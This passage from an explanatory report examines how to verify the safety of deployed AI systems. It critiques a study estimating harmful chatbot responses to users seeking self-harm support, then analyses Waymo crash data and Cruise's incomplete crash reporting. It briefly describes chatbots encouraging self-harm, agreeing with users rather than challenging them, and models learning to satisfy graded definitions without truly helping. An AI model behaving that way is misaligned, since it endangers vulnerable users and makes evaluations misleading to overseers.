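Mengesha and colleagues combined much more varied sources to find out whether chatbots are becoming safer for people who talk to them about suicide or self-harm. Their method starts with a question in a fixed format that specifies a subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT). They asked about conversations between US users and chatbots (the subject) in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the opportunity). They wanted to know how often the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them (the risk event), in a calendar year (the timeframe).

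Analysts then estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available, which is ranked in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, tier 2 combines several proxies, and tier 3 relies on a range of values from experts. In tier 4, analysts make no estimate. Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates.

No complete count of these conversations exists, so Mengesha and colleagues used tier 2. The central figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, this would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

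To scale this up, the researchers took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave about 34 million US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Multiplying these by 0.15% gives about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. Adding up the weekly figures gives about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

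The calculation counts each user once per week, although the researchers call the units conversations. A user with five such conversations in a week counts once, while one long conversation over three weeks counts three times.

They then used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate the share of harmful responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

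| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harm (harmful responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per exposure therefore fell to about 0.56 of its former level. The paper inverts this ratio, printing it as 3/1.7, which would be an increase, but its conclusion is correct. The framework classifies a harm as "mitigating" when exposure rises and harm per exposure falls, even if total harm rises, as it did here. A harm is "escalating" when both exposure and harm per exposure rise, "concentrating" when exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" when both fall.

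To allow for uncertainty, the researchers guessed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. They reported 58.6% of draws as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating.

These figures adjust the shares of draws in each category to penalize draws that point in opposite directions. By the paper's formulas, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating, and the remaining 4% show a change too small to classify. The method then lowers the classifiable total from about 96% to about 68%, which is roughly the difference between the mitigating and escalating shares.

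The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of harmful responses. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures are too high, and the error cancels when one is divided by the other. Counting the exposure error as part of the harm error, with the same guessed factors, would raise the mitigating result to about 80%. But this greater confidence would be justified only if the shares of harmful responses were reliable.

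### How much depends on OpenAI

The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models, because the number of users largely cancels out. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the results are not representative of ordinary use. The true numbers of harmful responses are therefore probably well below 2.4 and 4 million.

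The trend could still be right if ordinary responses improved in proportion, and there is some evidence that they did. Between two versions of GPT-5, the share of bad responses in an automated test on self-harm fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI estimates a similar reduction, 65%, in real conversations.

Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the 87% reduction implied by a drop from 60% to 8%. Suppose the share fell by only 52%, from 60% to 29%, starting in August 2025. About 55% of the year's conversations took place after July, so the average for 2025 would be 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 29% = 43%. Harm per exposure would then fall to about 0.7 of its former level instead of 0.56.

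OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good response, used them to train the model and scored the model against them. A model can learn to satisfy such definitions without becoming equally good at helping people. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

Applying one company's figures to every chatbot is the most obvious weakness, but it may not reverse the trend. Suppose the harmful share began at 60% for every chatbot, and that in 2025 ChatGPT accounted for two-thirds of use and its harmful share fell to 33%. If the other chatbots stayed at 60%, the overall share would be 42%. Even if they rose to 100%, it would be only 55%. The overall figure could still hide a serious problem. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues note that chatbots of this kind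 tend to agree with users instead of challenging them.

The 0.15% is also uncertain. OpenAI states that its detection method has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change materially. If 0.1% of users showed these signs, and the method caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, the estimate would still be 0.15%, and nearly half the flags would be false. The figure could also be too low for the researchers' question, which includes anyone who seeks support about self-harm, because it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

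The incident databases provide little independent confirmation. The researchers counted 2 harms in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, which they describe as consistent with the direction of their main estimate. But nearly all the increase comes from two entries, one of which is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Part of the apparent confirmation therefore counts the same source twice. The database also had only two matching entries for 2024, and the method's rule is to abstain when either year has fewer than three.

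Annual totals hide an estimated fall in harmful responses in the second half of 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful responses a week in January 2024 and roughly 145,000 in July 2025, but only 29,000 in December 2025. Estimated harm was much higher in 2025 than in 2024, yet slightly lower in the last month than in the first. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect such reversals.

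All these figures describe the chatbot's output. They don't show how many people harmed themselves, or how many would have done so without the chatbot.

### When sources disagree

Sources that seem to conflict often measure different things. The benefits agency has three error rates for the same month's denials: 31% among appealed denials, 10% in a random review, and 4% when successful appeals are counted as a share of all denials. Their average is 15%, which isn't the error rate of any real group. Evaluators should therefore compare populations, definitions, units and dates before averaging results.

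Mengesha and colleagues faced a harder conflict when they studied AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial organisations. In two successive annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed data breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The reports didn't give the organisation's size for about 70% of the sector's breaches, and their data contributors change from year to year. The fall could therefore reflect changes in the records rather than in the attacks, so the researchers declined to name a trend.

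If two sources measure the same thing, evaluators can check whether chance could explain the difference between their results. Suppose two independent reviews of random samples of denials find error rates of 10%, plus or minus 2.6 points, and 12%, plus or minus 3 points. The margin of error for the difference is √(2.6² + 3²), or about 4 points, so chance could easily explain the 2-point gap. Weighting each result by 1/margin² gives a combined rate of 10.9%, plus or minus 2 points.

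If the second review had found 18%, the same calculation would give 13.4%, also plus or minus 2 points. This range, 11.4% to 15.4%, excludes both reviews' results. Probably either one review is flawed or the reviewers disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the average would hide this. Until the evaluators find the reason, they should report both results, or a range from about 7% to 21%.

Evaluators should also remove one source at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Without OpenAI's figures, the self-harm study would have only a few individual cases and no estimate of exposure or of the share of harmful responses. Several sources provide evidence that chatbot use grew, and ChatGPT's responses probably improved by OpenAI's definition. There is too little evidence to state how many harmful responses people received.

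Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when experts can't agree on a range, or when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. They found no usable estimate of how many people US police wrongly arrest because of facial recognition. The public record contains only a few cases a year. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs.

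The factor of 100 is a convention, and a range that fails the test can still be useful. If experts estimated that an AI system seriously injures between 1,000 and 150,000 people a year, the rule would require evaluators to abstain, even though the lowest figure would justify action. Evaluators should therefore publish the range and explain why they can't narrow it.

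## How has this been done for self-driving cars?

Outsiders can check driverless cars more thoroughly than any other deployed AI system. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how many miles its cars drive, and police, insurers and a federal regulator keep records of crashes. Together, these records are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. There is much less evidence on deaths, and nobody can make the same comparison for companies that don't publish their mileage.

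### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). Setting this chance to 5% gives

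m = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

We can therefore be 95% confident that a fleet that drives this far without a death is no deadlier than human drivers. This is the rule of three, applied to miles instead of cases. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

In RAND's example, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also describes, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Another objected that developers already have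 evidence from design and testing, and safe miles add to it. This is reasonable, but most of that earlier evidence comes from the developer.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The fleet has nearly reached RAND's distance, but it has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Evaluators must count this crash even though the Waymo was standing still, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong.

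The required distance also depends on the human benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger counted human drivers in fatal crashes in four areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. Their study is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

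| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, RAND's figure | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, US, 2022 | 1.34 | 224 million |
| Drivers in fatal crashes, Waymo's areas | 2.2 | 136 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate for those areas, the expected number was 1.1, and the chance of having none was about one in three. Over 271 million miles at that rate, the expected number is six. Waymo's record would then be significantly better than the human one if it had at most one fatal crash, while two would fall just short of significance.

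### What each record leaves out

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The company has five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes monthly. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

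Before the current version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* took effect in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact. Now they can leave out a less serious crash if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. A fall in reports after that date could therefore come from the new threshold alone. NHTSA also warns that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so the counts aren't crash rates.

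The companies write the descriptions of the crashes and can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how this and other features of the data can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies describe the crashes. In 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag opened, the description did not mention it.

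Towing can be a misleading measure of a crash's severity, although it seems objective. Operators tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed towing and 159 after which the other vehicle did. When he counted any crash with a tow as serious, serious crashes while reversing looked ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of these reversing crashes qualified as serious.

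Police records miss many crashes because people often don't report them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. Comparing every contact that Waymo reports with the crashes human drivers report to the police would therefore be unfair to Waymo.

Insurance claims don't depend on either reporting system. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, Waymo had 86% fewer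 property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Liability claims mainly reflect crashes for which somebody holds the insured driver responsible, so they provide little information about crashes that other drivers caused. They can also take years to settle. The injury result is based on only two claims, when about 26 would be expected from human drivers, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Waymo still describes the comparison with the newest cars as under peer review. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade body for insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

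### Waymo's comparison and an independent one

Waymo's current figures build on a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The paper covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin and divides crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

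Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from the counts, and they account only for random variation.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
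| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% | 79–85% |

There is therefore enough data to draw conclusions about injuries and airbag deployments, and the large reduction in serious injuries is unlikely to be due to chance. But Waymo counts an injury as serious only after a police report confirms it, and lists cases without a report as unknown. If five more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86% instead of 95%.

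The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Waymo assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of their injury crashes, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, so the adjustment increases the estimated reduction from 74% to 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it probably understates the reductions in those two categories.

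Teoh and colleagues avoided the adjustment by judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, involving several companies, and excluded those that weren't crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. Of the 736 crashes left, 159 qualified, including those marked "maybe", and 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a driver.

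That gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction (interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. The study is a preprint and its central judgement is subjective. But the police were involved in 68% of the crashes marked "yes" and 16% of those marked "no", which suggests the judgements were sensible.

### How the answer moves

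The definition of a crash matters more than any other choice. In the counts from Teoh and colleagues, the same fleet over the same 50 million miles can look much more dangerous or much safer than human drivers, depending on which crashes are counted.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
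| Police-reportable, "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable, "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Evaluators also need to measure human and self-driving crash rates in the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so evaluators should compare its rate with 3.3. If they used 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 70% worse.

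In San Francisco, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which streets the human benchmark covers. Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. With the same 32% adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is about 1.87. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the IIHS one. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer, since dense city streets have more crashes, but it depends more on Waymo's modelling. In Phoenix the two benchmarks are nearly identical.

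Neither comparison includes freeways, and neither can fully match driving conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that crashes at lower speeds tend to be less severe. Nobody has mileage by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't correct for the difference in speed limits. Results from one city may not hold in another. In Austin, Waymo's estimated crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that estimate rests on two crashes in about half a million miles.

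An empty car also has nobody inside to injure, which is a real benefit but isn't evidence of better driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Injuries occurred or couldn't be ruled out in 19% of the crashes with an empty car and 45% of those with an occupied one. If all 64 cars had carried passengers and the 45% rate had applied to them all, the reduction in such crashes would have been 66% instead of 75%.

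Finally, the average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right benchmark for deciding whether Waymo improves on current traffic, but it can't show whether Waymo drives better than an attentive, sober person. Calculating a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody knows.

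### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had initially shown it only footage up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown the full video. Cruise hired a law firm, which later found that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm also found that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video in those meetings. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations everywhere that month. In 2024 it agreed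 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting.

In the first account, another driver had caused the collision and the robotaxi had braked. The full video showed that the robotaxi had then moved with a person underneath it, which Teoh and colleagues say likely injured her further. A statistical comparison could not have revealed this, because the event counts as one injury crash in either account. Regulators needed the complete recording, which Cruise controlled.

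Cruise is also missing from the crash-rate comparisons by Waymo and the IIHS. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but they didn't have suitable mileage data to calculate how often Cruise's cars crashed. The higher share could mean that Cruise had more police-reportable crashes or fewer minor ones.

### Objections to the Waymo results

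Waymo's own staff wrote most of the studies in its favour. Waymo says that its methods have passed peer review and that it publishes its mileage and the identifiers of the crash reports so others can repeat the calculations. The IIHS result is stronger support but not fully independent, because it also relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Errors in either would affect both comparisons.

Those errors would have to be very large to reverse the result. Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, or if it had failed to report about 139 similar crashes. The Cruise case shows that a company can leave out an important fact, but hiding 139 crashes from other drivers, police and insurers would be much harder. A few unreported serious injuries would be easier to miss, and they would matter more because Waymo's total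 for that category is only three.

The uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers comes almost entirely from Waymo's smaller sample. With 64 Waymo crashes, the margin of error is about 1.96/√64, or 25% of Waymo's rate. The 900,000 human crashes add almost nothing to it, and using fewer of them would not make the comparison fairer. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is therefore mistaken to object that the samples are too unequal, with 50 million miles for Waymo and 222 billion for human drivers.

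The objection about rare events is more serious. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts cite catastrophic crashes and the cars' restriction to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A software fault could affect the whole fleet at once, and there would be little warning of it in millions of ordinary miles. Miles driven with older software are also weaker evidence about a new version. Waymo itself doesn't treat its crash record as proof that a new version is safe enough to release. It relies on a separate safety assessment.

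Critics also ask how much of Waymo's safety record is due to its software, since its staff can assist the cars remotely. NHTSA's data don't show whether a person gave the car advice or controlled it. This hardly matters to a passenger or pedestrian, because the crash rate already includes the effect of any help, but it does matter for predicting future crash rates. If each assistant had to help twice as many cars, the crash rate might rise even if the software stayed the same.

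Robotaxis' effect on road safety depends on how people would have travelled otherwise, as well as on the crash rate. If a robotaxi drives 16 miles, including those without a passenger, to replace a 10-mile trip in an ordinary car, an 82% lower injury-crash rate per mile still means about 71% fewer injury crashes. If it replaces a bus or train journey, it may add crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the safety benefit. The crash comparisons don't measure this effect.

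### What chatbots and software agents lack

Verification worked for Waymo because several conditions held at once. For chatbots and software agents, most of them are missing.

| Condition | Waymo's cars | Chatbots and software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles, published by city | Messages, sessions or tool calls, which operators count differently and rarely publish in full |
| Outside records of harm | Police, insurers and other road users | Often none |
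| Human benchmark | Crashes and mileage from the same area | Seldom any record of how people did the same task |
| Duty to report | Most crashes, including many without injuries | Mainly serious or catastrophic harm, and only in some places |
| Public data on single cases | Most fields of each crash report | Mostly news stories and what companies choose to disclose |

The missing outside record is probably the hardest to replace. A law could require a chatbot company to publish its number of conversations, but a person who follows bad medical advice at home leaves no record comparable to a police report. Software agents are a partial exception because the systems they enter may keep logs. However, the owners of those systems often didn't notice the 2026 intrusions.

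The benefits agency's assistant can be verified more like a self-driving car than a chatbot, because the agency can count the assistant's decisions, an appeals panel records some of its mistakes, and old files show how caseworkers decided similar claims. The agency could publish these figures every month with existing technology.

Even for cars, verification depends on one company being willing to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. They also consider their own method unsustainable, because three researchers can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.
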